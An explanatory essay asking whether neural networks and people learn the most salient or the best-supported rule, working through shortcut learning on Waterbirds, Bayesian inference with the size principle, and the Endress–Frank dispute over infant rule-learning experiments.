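# Do neural networks learn the most salient regularity or the best-supported one?

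## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, and the examples usually fit more than one rule. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of pictures that illustrates this, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds sit in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds sit in front of a forest. A network could learn to recognise the bird, or it could learn to recognise the water, mostly ignore the bird, and still get nearly all of those pictures right.

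A regularity, or rule, is any pattern in the training data that a learner could use to judge new items. Researchers disagree about which regularity a learner picks up. On the Bayesian view, it weighs the candidate rules and settles on the one the data support best, after allowing for how plausible each rule was beforehand. On the salience view, it picks up whatever it notices, extracts or remembers most easily, whether or not the data support that regularity best. The dispute comes from psychology, where Endress (2013) set it out in *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction* while attacking a Bayesian model of how infants learn syllable patterns. For neural networks, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, similarly distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract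 it from the input.

### Features, labels and gradient descent

Each training example pairs an input with a label. In Waterbirds, the input is a picture and the label is "waterbird" or "landbird". A feature is any property of the input that could help predict the label, such as the kind of bird, the background or the colour of the plumage. The dataset's creators want the bird to decide the label, so the bird is the core feature. The background is a shortcut feature, which is an easier feature that agrees with the core feature in training but not reliably elsewhere. The terms "core" and "shortcut" describe what people want from the network, since nothing in the pictures marks the bird as the right feature to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grant in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

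A network computes its answer from the input by means of many adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number for how wrong the answers are, and training usually tries to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step the training program works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. It then moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

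new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The program repeats this many times over.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows what the procedure can and cannot determine. One input represents the bird and the other the background, each +1 for land and −1 for water. The output is *a* × bird + *b* × background, the label is +1 for a landbird and −1 for a waterbird, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. Both weights start at zero, and the first training picture shows a landbird in front of a forest. The output is 0, the loss is 1, and the slope of the loss is −2 for each weight, so a step size of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.2. The output is now 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. Further steps on pictures where bird and background match move both weights towards 0.5, where the loss is zero.

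But weights of 1 for the bird and 0 for the background also give zero loss, and so do weights of 0 and 1, so the training loss can't be used to choose among the three networks. They give the same answer on every matching picture. On a landbird in front of a lake, the network with equal weights outputs 0 (undecided), the one that uses only the bird outputs +1 (landbird), and the one that uses only the background outputs −1 (waterbird). Only training on a picture where bird and background don't match moves the two weights in opposite directions. Training the undecided network on the landbird in front of a lake would raise the bird's weight and lower the background's.

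### Why a good score does not settle it

Waterbirds contains some pictures of this kind, but not many. Sagawa and colleagues count 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *SwordBench* (2026), a paper on methods for steering image models, lists 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the remaining 184 are landbirds on water.

| Picture | Training images | Label if the bird decides | Label if the background decides |
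|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | landbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | waterbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | 184 | landbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | waterbird | landbird |

The two rules agree on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, so a network that used the background alone would score 95% in training. Even a perfect training score would not prove that the network had learned to recognise birds, because with enough weights it could rely on the background and memorise the 240 exceptions.

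Researchers normally guard against memorising with a test set, a batch of images that the network never sees during training. If they split one pool of images at random, the training and test sets come from the same distribution, and the test is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Memorised exceptions don't help on such a test, but the background still gives the right label about 95% of the time, because the test set shares the training set's coincidences. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network has to tell stars from moons. In training, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules pass an i.i.d. test equally well.

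In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those predictors may behave very differently on other data, even if their training differed only in the random seed.

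A network may rely on a shortcut because the training data support it, rather than because it is salient. For example, photographs of skin lesions sometimes include ink marks that a doctor drew around a lesion that looked cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so an ideal Bayesian with the same photographs would use the ink too, although it will be missing when the network has to make the diagnosis itself. Reliance on a shortcut therefore does not by itself support the salience view. It matters how well the shortcut predicted the label in training, so Hermann and colleagues compare a network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

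### The conflict test

Testing a learner on items where the possible rules give different answers can show which rule it has picked up. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrow this design from experiments on people. The learner sees green diamonds with the made-up label "dax" and purple circles with the label "fep", so colour and shape predict the label equally well. The learner then sees a green circle. It will call the circle a dax if it goes by colour and a fep if it goes by shape. The score is the learner's accuracy on the new combination, with one feature treated as correct, minus 0.5. A score of 0 means no preference between the features, +0.5 means complete reliance on the feature treated as correct, and −0.5 means complete reliance on the other.

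The Waterbirds test set is a larger conflict test. Sagawa and colleagues put half of the landbirds on water and half of the waterbirds on land, so the background alone gives the right label only half the time. A test on data that differ systematically from the training data, like this one, is called out-of-distribution. Their average test accuracy weights each of the four groups by its share of the *training* set, so a network that used only the background would still average about 95% while getting every picture in the two conflicting groups wrong. The accuracy within those two groups is therefore the relevant score.

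Conflict tests are also limited because a surface pattern that nobody thought of may give the same answers as the rule the experimenters had in mind, as *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) explains for experiments on grammar. Experimenters can add items that rule out any particular rival, but they cannot rule out all of them. In the stars and moons example, moving the shapes to random positions would expose a network that relies on location, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass until someone randomised the sizes as well. A learner also need not follow a single rule. The toy network with both weights at 0.5 uses the bird and the background equally, and a conflict test would show it as having no preference.

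### Bayes' rule

The Bayesian view needs a way of weighing rules, and Bayes' rule supplies it. How strongly a learner should believe a rule after seeing some data depends on how plausible the rule was beforehand (the prior), multiplied by how probable the data would be if the rule were true (the likelihood). The result is the posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

or, in symbols, P(rule | data) ∝ P(rule) × P(data | rule). The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the products into probabilities one divides each by their sum over all the candidate rules, but a comparison of two rules can skip that step.

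A learner sees twenty labelled bird pictures, nineteen in which the bird and background match and one of a landbird on water. If the bird always decides the label, the twenty labels have a likelihood of 1. If the label instead follows the background 95% of the time, their likelihood is 0.95^19 × 0.05, or about 0.019. The data therefore favour the bird rule by about 53 to 1. A learner that initially considered the background rule a hundred times more plausible would still favour it by roughly 2 to 1. With forty pictures in the same proportions, the data would favour the bird rule by about 2,800 to 1, and the same learner would come to favour the bird rule.

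This calculation assumes that the learner can see which bird is in the picture. A network has to work that out from pixels, which may be much harder than telling whether the background is blue. The example also shows why the two views are hard to tell apart. A Bayesian learner can also end up relying on the background if its prior favors the background strongly enough or if there is little data. If a network relies on a salient feature, someone could always try to describe that salience as a prior.

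### Three senses of "support"

"Support" is a loose word, and experiments differ in what they vary under that name.

Hermann and colleagues vary predictivity, the share of training examples on which a feature alone gives the right label. In Waterbirds, the bird has a predictivity of 100% and the background 95%. In their artificial datasets, they hold the core feature's predictivity at 90% and vary the shortcut's from just above 50% to 90%. They separately control how easy each feature is to extract.

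Endress is concerned with specificity, meaning how few of the possible items a rule allows. Three syllables make 27 possible triplets, but only 6 have the form of *ba-li-li*, with one syllable followed by a different syllable twice. Someone who hears only triplets of that form could conclude that the last two syllables must match, or merely that every item consists of spoken syllables. Both rules fit everything the person has heard, so they don't differ in predictivity, but the rule about matching syllables is far more specific. The Bayesian model that Endress criticises favours the more specific rule, by an assumption known as the size principle. In the bird example, neither rule is more specific, because the bird rule and the background rule each allow exactly one label for every picture.

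Support can also mean the number of examples, particularly the number that tell the rules apart. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) trains language models mostly on sentences that fit two kinds of grammatical rule, one based on word order and one on sentence structure. It then mixes in a controlled share of sentences that support only the structural rule. Raising that share also makes the word-order rule less predictive, so the two senses of support overlap in this design. They can also vary separately, since going from twenty bird pictures to forty left the predictivity of the background at 95% but squared the odds in favour of the bird.

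These quantities can vary independently, so a result about one need not hold for the others. If people choose the less specific of two rules that both fit every example, it does not follow that a network will ignore a feature that gives the right label more often.

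## How a Bayesian learner ranks rules

For the labelled bird pictures, the likelihood in Bayes' rule was the probability of the labels. Someone who hears the syllable triplets *pu-li-li* and *ba-pu-pu* has only two unlabelled examples of whatever pattern the speaker is following. The learner can still ask how likely the speaker was to produce these two triplets and not others.

### The size principle

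Suppose the speaker picks each triplet at random from those the rule allows, and may pick the same one twice. If a rule *h* allows |*h*| items, each item has a probability of 1/|*h*|, and the likelihood of *n* examples is

P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n* if every example fits *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A rule that allows fewer items gives each one more probability, and its advantage over a broader rule multiplies with every further example that fits both. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) call this the size principle in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*.

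The syllables *pu*, *li* and *ba* make 27 triplets. Six have the pattern ABB, like the two the learner heard, and Endress also counts the three with the pattern AAA, in which all three syllables are the same. The table gives the likelihoods after the learner has heard two ABB triplets and after it has heard a third.

| Rule | Triplets it allows | Likelihood after two | Likelihood after three |
|---|---|---|---|
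| AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ABB | 6 | 1/36 | 1/216 |
| Any triplet | 27 | 1/729 | 1/19,683 |

The examples contradict AAA, the most specific of the three rules, but fit the other two. With equal priors, ABB is favored over "any triplet" by (27/6)^2, or about 20 to 1, after two triplets and by about 91 to 1 after three. A learner who initially thought "any triplet" a hundred times more plausible would favor ABB after the fourth. No example contradicts "any triplet", but a speaker choosing freely among all 27 triplets would be unlikely to keep picking from the same six.

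By the same arithmetic, a rule that allowed only *pu-li-li* and *ba-pu-pu* would beat ABB by 9 to 1. The 27 triplets can form about 134 million different sets, and if a learner gave every set the same prior, the size principle would always rank the set containing only the examples first. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that learning from examples requires a prior that puts most of its weight on relatively few rules.

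The learner can judge a new item without committing to one rule, by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that allow it. If ABB and "any triplet" are the only candidates and start out equal, the probability that *ba-ba-li* belongs is 18% after one ABB triplet, about 5% after two and 1% after three. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, argues that this is why people sometimes seem to judge by resemblance and at other times by a rule. While several rules remain plausible, acceptance falls gradually as items differ more from the examples, but it becomes all-or-none once one rule has nearly all the probability.

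### Frank and Tenenbaum's three models

The Bayesian account of infant rule learning that Endress attacks comes from a 2011 paper by Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum. A rule in their models specifies, for each position in a triplet, a particular syllable, a match with another position, or anything at all. Rules can therefore combine requirements. Of the 27 triplets above, 9 begin with a repeated syllable and 9 end in *li*, but only 3 do both, so the combined rule beats either simple one if every example fits it. (LouAnn Gerken's studies of infants turn on a case like this.)

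Frank and Tenenbaum provide three versions of the Bayesian learner in *rules*, the public code for their paper. The first assumes a single rule and perfect memory, and computes the exact posterior. Frank (2013) writes in *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater* that this version has no free parameters and always learns the correct rule perfectly. It can still separate easier patterns from harder ones by how much the probabilities it assigns differ between items that fit a pattern and less probable items that break it. But Endress points out that after ten thousand triplets ending in *di*, a single triplet with another ending would reduce the likelihood of the *di* rule to zero.

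The first model also predicts some differences between experiments, because how strongly an example favours a specific rule depends on how many alternatives there are. In one study, five-month-olds learned repetition patterns better from syllables paired with shapes than from either alone. By Endress's figures, an eighth of all possible triplets follow the repetition pattern when only syllables or only shapes are used. With syllable-shape pairs, there are 262,144 possible triplets and only one in 64 follows it, so each example favours the repetition rule by 64 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

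The second model adds memory noise through one free parameter, α, the probability of remembering a triplet correctly. In the corrected formula on the code page, a triplet that breaks the rule has a likelihood of (1 − α)/|*S*| rather than zero, where |*S*| is the number of possible triplets. (The correction changed the paper's results slightly, but as far as Frank and Tenenbaum know, it affected none of their claims.) For the probabilities to sum to one, a triplet that fits the rule must have a likelihood of α/|*h*| + (1 − α)/|*S*|. With α at 0.9 and 27 possible triplets, each ABB triplet multiplies the odds of ABB over "any triplet" by about 4.2, compared with 4.5 in the first, noiseless model, and each exception divides them by ten. Two ABB triplets and one exception would leave ABB ahead by 1.7 to 1, whereas the first model would have ruled ABB out.

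The third model allows several rules at once, so it must also infer which examples belong to which rule. There are too many possible groupings to check them all, so the program approximates the posterior by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one part of the answer at random while holding the rest fixed. This model has two free parameters.

Frank describes all three models as ideal observers, meaning baselines that show what follows from stated assumptions. He denies that the paper claimed infants are optimal. But all three models assume that learners prefer the more specific rule, and Endress disputes that they do.

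### One Dalmatian or three

The best-known evidence that people follow the size principle comes from word learning. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of objects that a puppet called by made-up names. On some trials the students saw one "fep", such as a Dalmatian. On others they saw three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals, all called feps. The students then picked the other feps from 24 pictures.

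After seeing one Dalmatian as an example of a word, most participants extended the word to dogs in general. After three Dalmatians, they mostly kept it to Dalmatians, even though the two extra examples ruled out no meanings that the first had left open. After three different dogs, they chose 91% of the other dogs and 4% of the other animals. After three different animals, they chose 87% of the other animals.

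Xu and Tenenbaum then ran two experiments with three- and four-year-olds, using toys. In the second, the experimenter either named one toy three times or named three similar toys once each, so all the children heard the word equally often. The percentages below show how often people accepted a new object, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples | Same narrow kind (such as a breed) | Same everyday kind (such as dogs) | Same broad kind (such as animals) |
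|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three near-identical examples | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one toy named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three similar toys named once each | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The children's results are hard to explain by counting how often a word and a feature occur together, because that count is the same in both conditions.

To compare the adults' choices with a Bayesian model, Xu and Tenenbaum grouped the objects by how similar people rated them and treated each group as a possible meaning. The model's predictions correlated with the average choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 when they gave everyday kinds such as "dog" a tenfold boost in the prior. The 0.99 is limited evidence for the model, because they chose the size of the boost to fit just twelve averages. Removing the size principle, so that every consistent meaning had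 a likelihood of 1, was a more informative test. The model could then produce the gradual fall-off after one example, but not the narrowing after three.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested a Hebbian network, a simple neural network that strengthens the connection between a feature and a word when the two occur together. It failed in the same way. Every Dalmatian is also a dog, so three Dalmatians strengthen the word's connection to the feature "dog" exactly as much as its connection to "Dalmatian". Xu and Tenenbaum argue that networks trained by backpropagation, the usual way of computing the slopes for gradient descent, have the same problem, though they did not simulate one. They allow that a network could acquire some version of the size principle if it learned faster from more specific features.

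The size principle can also help rank meanings that overlap without either containing the other, like bird and background in Waterbirds. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Sandeep Prasada and colleagues, in which people saw an irregular lump of an unfamiliar material. Given one lump, people preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. Given several lumps of the same shape and material, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named a kind of object. The size principle explains the switch if there are more possible shapes than materials, because a category defined by one shape is then smaller than one defined by one material. But nobody counted the shapes or materials, so this explanation assumes which category is smaller.

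Spencer, Perone and colleagues doubt that the narrowing after three examples requires Bayesian inference. They propose that it comes from memory and from comparing the examples. In their experiments, people narrowed the word's meaning only when the examples appeared together, whether they saw three examples or six. A learner that just multiplied likelihoods would get the same odds whether it saw the toys side by side or one after another. Seeing them together could still affect a Bayesian learner with a poor memory, but these results make it harder to treat the narrowing as proof that people compute category sizes.

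### Where the examples come from

The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. In another study, which Xu and Tenenbaum summarise in the same article, an experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each of them a fep. Adults and preschoolers applied the word only to that narrow kind of object. In a second condition, the experimenter named only the first object and asked the learner to find two more, offering children a sticker if they got both right. The children chose objects that looked like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that they were feps. Learners in this condition had essentially the same three examples, but they extended the word more broadly.

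A Bayesian account can explain the difference. If the experimenter draws examples from the things the word applies to, examples that all come from one narrow kind are evidence that the word has a narrow meaning. A child who doesn't yet know the meaning can't choose examples this way, so the similarity of the child's choices reflects only caution. Psychologists call the first situation strong sampling. Under weak sampling, items are chosen independently of the rule, and the learner then finds out whether each one fits.

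Under weak sampling, someone would draw syllable triplets at random from all 27, and a teacher would answer "yes" or "no" to each. If the first two draws are *pu-li-li* and *ba-pu-pu*, and the teacher says "yes" both times, the likelihood is (1/27)^2 under both ABB and "any triplet", because the draws don't depend on the rule and both rules guarantee a "yes" to each. ABB therefore loses its 20-to-1 lead. To separate the two rules, the learner needs just one triplet that gets a "no", such as *ba-ba-li*, which eliminates "any triplet".

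### Classifiers and sequence models

An image classifier learns under weak sampling, because it takes the picture as given and assigns probabilities to the possible labels. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so minimizing it makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss does not depend on how probable the picture was.

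With the green diamonds called "dax" and the purple circles called "fep", the colour rule and the shape rule both give every training label a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whether the learner sees ten examples or a million, and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. The learner still prefers the rule it found more plausible at the start, by the same margin. The prior might favour simpler rules, for example. Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) recount how early psychologists measured a concept's complexity by the way it combined simple features, as in "large and red and round". But a preference for simpler rules is different from a preference for more specific ones, and neither comes from the labels.

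The classifier can still weigh predictivity, as in the earlier calculation with twenty bird pictures. How specific a rule is about the *labels* would also matter, because a rule that narrowed each picture to two equally likely labels would get a likelihood of only 1/2 per picture.

A language model differs in that it predicts each word or fragment of text from what came before. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each piece yields a probability for the whole sequence. If a model had learned the ABB rule for the three syllables, it would give the first syllable a probability of 1/3, the second 1/2 (since it must differ from the first) and the third 1. The product is 1/6, the same probability the size principle assigns to each ABB triplet. A model that treated every triplet as equally likely would give 1/27. The first model has a loss of about 2.6 bits per triplet and the second about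 4.8 bits, so training that lowers the loss does favour the more specific rule. It favours memorising even more, since a model that gave a probability of 1/2 to each of two particular triplets would have a loss of only 1 bit on them.

Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network behaves this way, and the answer may depend on which predictions the loss includes. If the same language model read a triplet and then answered "yes" or "no", and training penalised only errors in the answer, it would be in the same position as the classifier.

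### A fair test

To test whether a network follows the evidence, an experimenter needs training data that favour one of the rules under the network's loss. The green diamonds don't provide that, so an ideal Bayesian with a suitable prior could sort them by colour too. The experimenter could make colour less predictive, or add some green circles whose labels follow the shape. The data would then favour shape, and the experimenter could compare a network that kept relying on colour with a learner that weighed the labels properly.

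A test of specificity needs a model that assigns probabilities to items, and examples that the experimenter draws from the narrower rule. Under the size principle, each new ABB triplet should multiply the odds of ABB over "any triplet" by 4.5. The experimenter can therefore vary the number of examples and check whether the model assigns less probability to triplets that break the pattern as the number grows. A test with only one training set could not show whether a preference came from the examples or already existed.

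The number of examples is also easy to confuse with the amount of training. Networks usually go through the same training set many times, and each pass changes the weights without adding evidence. Similarly, the children who heard one toy named three times narrowed the word's meaning less than those who saw three toys. An experiment on networks should therefore vary the number of distinct examples while keeping training steps fixed.

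## The experiments on people and the dispute over them

Someone who hears *pu-li-li* and *ba-pu-pu* might notice the repeated syllable without considering how many other triplets the speaker could have chosen. Endress thinks people learn such rules in roughly this way. He proposes that they rely on two simple mechanisms, which he calls perceptual or memory primitives, rather than comparing all possible rules. One detects repetitions, and the other remembers which items come at the beginning and end of a sequence.

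### Repetitions and edges

The repetition detector presumably works best when the repeated syllables are adjacent, as in ABB. It still works when one syllable separates them, as in ABA, although people find that pattern harder. It may fail when many syllables separate them. The memory for edges lets a listener notice that *pu-li-di* and *ra-no-di* both end in *di*.

Endress also assumes that people using these mechanisms learn better when they hear more examples or find the examples more interesting. When the examples fit several rules that people could learn separately, he assumes that people learn all of them and expect new items to follow them all. But he takes some rules to be more salient than others, so that people learn them more easily and notice more readily when an item breaks them. He defines the more salient of two rules as the one people choose when an experiment sets the two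 against each other, and doesn't try to derive which rules are more salient.

Endress, Scholl and Mehler (2005), in *The role of salience in the extraction of algebraic rules*, had already found that people could reliably generalise a repetition at the end of a sequence (ABCDEFF) but not one in the middle (ABCDDEF). People could easily discriminate particular repetitions in either position, so they weren't failing to hear the ones in the middle. Specificity can't explain the difference, because both patterns allow 151,200 sequences when each letter stands for a different one of ten syllables.

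Endress also describes an experiment with piano tones in which people readily learned ABB and ABA but stayed close to chance on the patterns "lowest, highest, middle" and "middle, highest, lowest", even after hundreds of trials with feedback. Frank and Tenenbaum's explanation is that such melodies fit many rules at once (the first tone is lower than the second, the second is higher than the third, and so on), so their model can't select one. Endress objected that a simple rising melody fits just as many rules, so people should find that hard too. He then tested 14 adults, who told rising melodies from falling ones on 88.9% of trials.

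In response, Frank ran the model on rising and falling melodies and found that it separates them well. A falling melody breaks nearly all the rules that a rising one fits, so the model assigns it a much higher surprise value. *How are Bayesian models really used?* (Endress, 2014) reports further simulations, which predict that repetitions should still be about 20% easier than rising or falling melodies, and about 42% easier if the melodies draw on 18 tones. The gap grows because 18 tones make 816 rising triplets but only 306 ABB triplets, so the repetition rule becomes relatively more specific. Endress considers this prediction wrong, since most people made almost no mistakes on the melodies. But a score of 88.9% leaves little room for repetitions to be easier, and the predicted percentages depend on how one converts the model's surprise values into correct answers.

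### Monkey calls against syllables

To test directly whether people prefer the more specific of two rules, Endress played 16 syllable triplets, once each, to 14 adult native English speakers. Half heard AAB triplets such as *ga-ga-gi*, and half heard ABB triplets such as *ga-gi-gi*. Every triplet a person heard followed the same repetition pattern and consisted of human syllables.

Endress then played pairs of new triplets and asked participants which triplet in each pair was like those they had heard. One had the familiar pattern but was made of rhesus monkey calls, while the other was made of syllables in the wrong pattern. Someone who had heard ABB triplets might have to choose between the syllables *wo-wo-ru* and an aggressive call followed by two screams. There were four such pairs, and everyone judged each pair twice.

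People chose the familiar pattern on 24.1% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. Ten of the 14 preferred the syllables, and four preferred the monkey calls.

This could have happened because people can't hear a repetition pattern in monkey calls. Endress therefore ran a control experiment in which another 14 adults heard the same syllable triplets and then chose between two triplets of monkey calls, one in the familiar pattern and one in the other. They chose the familiar pattern on 75.0% of trials.

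Both results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015 and p = 0.004), but the samples are small. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval for how often people choose the syllables runs from 56% to 96%.

### The argument and the objections to it

Endress's argument starts from the Bayesian models' dependence on the size principle. Frank accepts that the models depend on it but doesn't see this as a weakness, because other evidence supports the principle. He cites Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments with one or three Dalmatians, and studies in which infants were sensitive to how someone had drawn a sample.

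Endress replies that most of this evidence is irrelevant, confounded, or explained at least as well by models without the size principle. He also argues that this evidence wouldn't carry over to syllable patterns. People who learn the word for a kind of dog can estimate the category's size from dogs they have seen, but the models require infants to know how many triplets fit a rule when they have never heard most of them. He estimates that infants would have had to process about 900 triplets per second to list all the possibilities in the experiment with syllables and shapes.

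Frank answers that they don't need to list them, since adults and infants can judge roughly how many things there are without counting. Endress points out that people in those studies can see the dots they are judging, and that nobody can estimate the number of dots they haven't seen.

A learner could sometimes tell which of two rules is narrower without counting the triplets each allows. ABB, for example, must be narrower than "any triplet" because it is a special case of it. But this doesn't work for rules that merely overlap, and it doesn't show how much narrower one rule is. The Bayesian models need that amount because it determines how fast the evidence builds up.

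The rules in the monkey experiment do merely overlap once monkey calls count as possible sounds. Endress argues that the repetition pattern is still the more specific rule. By his count, the experiment used 12 different sounds, which make 1,728 triplets. Of these, 1,000 consist only of syllables, and 132 have the ABB pattern. (His list of materials has four test syllables and four calls rather than two of each, which would make 16 sounds, but the order of the rules is the same.)

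Frank and Tenenbaum's models don't contain the rule "syllables only". Their broadest rule allows anything, including monkey calls. Endress writes that the models include both kinds of rule, but this is true only while syllables are the only possible sounds. The missing rule doesn't defend the models, though, because there would be even less reason for a model that drew no distinction between syllables and monkey calls to reject the calls with the familiar pattern.

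If specificity alone decided what people choose, they should have chosen the monkey calls. Frank replies that the test gave people two cues, the pattern and the kind of sound, and that the kind of sound happened to be stronger. People might still prefer specific rules when no such striking cue competes with them. Endress had already granted that no experiment could show that specificity plays no role. In his reply to Frank, he adds that he meant the experiment to show that one can't take the size principle for granted, because other properties of the examples easily override it. He says he never meant to refute the principle.

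Endress and Frank therefore largely agree about what the data show but disagree about who has to provide more evidence. Endress thinks a model built on the size principle needs independent support from experiments on rule learning, while Frank thinks the support from word learning is enough to start with.

Frank also finds the result unsurprising, because people who thought they were doing a language task suddenly heard monkeys. Endress had anticipated this complaint. He agrees that the difference between syllables and monkey calls is probably much more salient than the difference between two repetition patterns, and says "this is exactly the point". But people heard no monkey calls until the test, so their choice may reflect how strange the calls sounded then, rather than which rule they had found easier to learn from the syllables.

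### Infants who heard "di"

The two accounts also explain a set of infant experiments differently. In *Decisions, decisions*, Gerken (2005) played infants syllable triplets that fitted more than one generalisation. Some infants heard AAB triplets with various final syllables. Others heard AAB triplets that always ended in *di*, such as *le-le-di*. There were also versions with the repeated syllable first and last. Gerken then tested whether the infants could tell the familiar repetition pattern from a different one in new triplets.

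When the new triplets didn't contain *di*, only the infants who had heard various endings told the patterns apart. The infants who had always heard *di* could do so only when the new triplets also contained it. Gerken concludes that infants made the generalisation statistically most consistent with the examples they had heard. But Endress notes that the difference between the two groups on the triplets without *di* was not significant.

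In a later experiment, which Endress also discusses, Gerken gave infants the triplets ending in *di* and then five more, three of which had the same repetition but no *di*. These infants did recognise the repetition pattern in new triplets without *di*. Other infants heard music instead of the *di* triplets, followed by the same five extra triplets, and showed no sign of having learned the pattern, so the five triplets were not enough by themselves.

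On the Bayesian explanation, the infants first learn the combined rule "starts with a repetition and ends in *di*". With eight syllables, each example favours this narrower rule over either simple rule by 8 to 1. A new triplet without *di* breaks the combined rule, whatever its repetition pattern, so the infants treat all such triplets alike. The three exceptions in the later experiment rule out the combined rule, so the infants learn the repetition rule instead.

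The explanation works neatly if a single exception is enough to reject a rule, but Endress finds it implausible that people would give up a rule so easily. The version of the model with memory noise tolerates some exceptions. If infants remember 90% of the triplets correctly, each *di* triplet multiplies the odds of the combined rule over the repetition rule by about 7.9, and each exception divides them by about 73. Three exceptions would therefore outweigh six *di* triplets but not seven.

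The model's prediction then depends on whether hearing the same triplet again counts as new evidence. Frank acknowledges that the models count only distinct triplets and calls this a major simplification. Endress replies that the model could fit Gerken's later result because it abandons a rule so easily, and that this is therefore not a minor flaw to fix.

Endress offers two explanations that don't require a combined rule. Infants may learn "starts with a repetition" and "ends in *di*" separately and expect new triplets to follow both. Every triplet without *di* then violates an expectation, so they react to all of them the same way. The exceptions get infants used to triplets without *di*, so their reactions can then show that they had also learned the repetition. Alternatively, the final syllable may be more salient than the repetition and influence infants' behavior more, until the exceptions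 get them used to triplets without *di*.

Frank objects that the first of these explanations assumes what it should explain. Endress says that infants expect triplets to follow "all of the patterns they have picked up", but doesn't say which patterns they can pick up. The triplets also fit rules like "ends in *di*, *je*, *li* or *we*" and "has three or four syllables". If infants had learned only those, they would have behaved differently. Frank argues that deriving predictions requires a list of possible rules and a way of deciding whether an item fits each one, and Frank and Tenenbaum's models provide both.

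According to Endress, Frank confuses the patterns that infants learn with the patterns that the experiment tests. Infants may well notice the number of syllables, but all the test triplets had three. Adults can learn a rule with four permitted endings if they hear enough examples. Further experiments are needed to determine which rules people can learn and which are most salient.

This reply answers the charge of circularity if researchers measure salience in one experiment and use it to predict the results of another. It doesn't provide the list that Frank asks for, and Endress grants that his approach can't explain why some patterns are more salient than others. But the Bayesian models don't either. Endress points out that Frank and Tenenbaum built a repetition detector into their models, although nothing about the task requires one. People find it easier to see that two lines are mirror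 images than that one repeats the other, and they seem unable to learn repetition patterns made of grammatical categories, such as noun-noun-verb.

### Do people combine the rules?

If infants or adults form a combined rule, they should treat an item that breaks only one part of it the same as an item that breaks both. Later experiments tested this on 80 English-speaking adults. Half heard six-syllable strings that began with a repeated syllable and ended in *di* (AABCD-*di*). The other half heard strings that began with *di* and ended with a repeated syllable (*di*-ABCDD). After hearing 36 strings in less than two minutes, both groups judged whether new strings belonged to the same language.

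| New string | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Follows both rules | 85% |
| Breaks one rule | 43% |
| Breaks both rules | 18% |

With a combined rule and perfect memory, the Bayesian model would almost always prefer strings that follow both rules. Adding memory noise wouldn't reproduce the difference between 43% and 18%, because once the combined rule has nearly all the probability, the noise makes a string with one violation just as likely as a string with two. A version of the model without the combined rule came closer to people's choices, which suggests that people learned the rules separately. The averages might also mix people who learned only one rule with people who learned only the other.

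People rejected strings that broke the *di* rule more often than strings that broke the repetition rule, although both rules allow equally many strings. This supports the idea that something besides specificity makes a rule easier to learn. In one of the two experiments, the test strings kept the *di* and the repetition but moved them to the wrong places, and people noticed changes to whichever pattern had come at the end of the string. Neither account had predicted this advantage for endings, but it fits more easily into an account that already includes a memory for edges.

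### "ABB in syllables"

If people can combine rules, the monkey experiment also shows something different. For people who heard ABB triplets, all 16 examples also fitted the narrower rule "ABB in syllables". Only 90 triplets follow this rule, by Endress's count of the sounds, and both test items break it.

| Rule | Triplets it allows | Monkey calls in ABB | Syllables in AAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB in syllables | 90 | break it | break it |
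| ABB | 132 | fit | break it |
| Syllables only | 1,000 | break it | fit |

With equal priors, 16 triplets favour "ABB in syllables" over plain ABB by about 460 to 1, and plain ABB over "syllables only" by about a hundred trillion to 1. An ideal learner with a perfect memory would therefore judge both test items wrong, but if it had to choose, it would use plain ABB and choose the monkey calls. The result would still contradict this version of the model.

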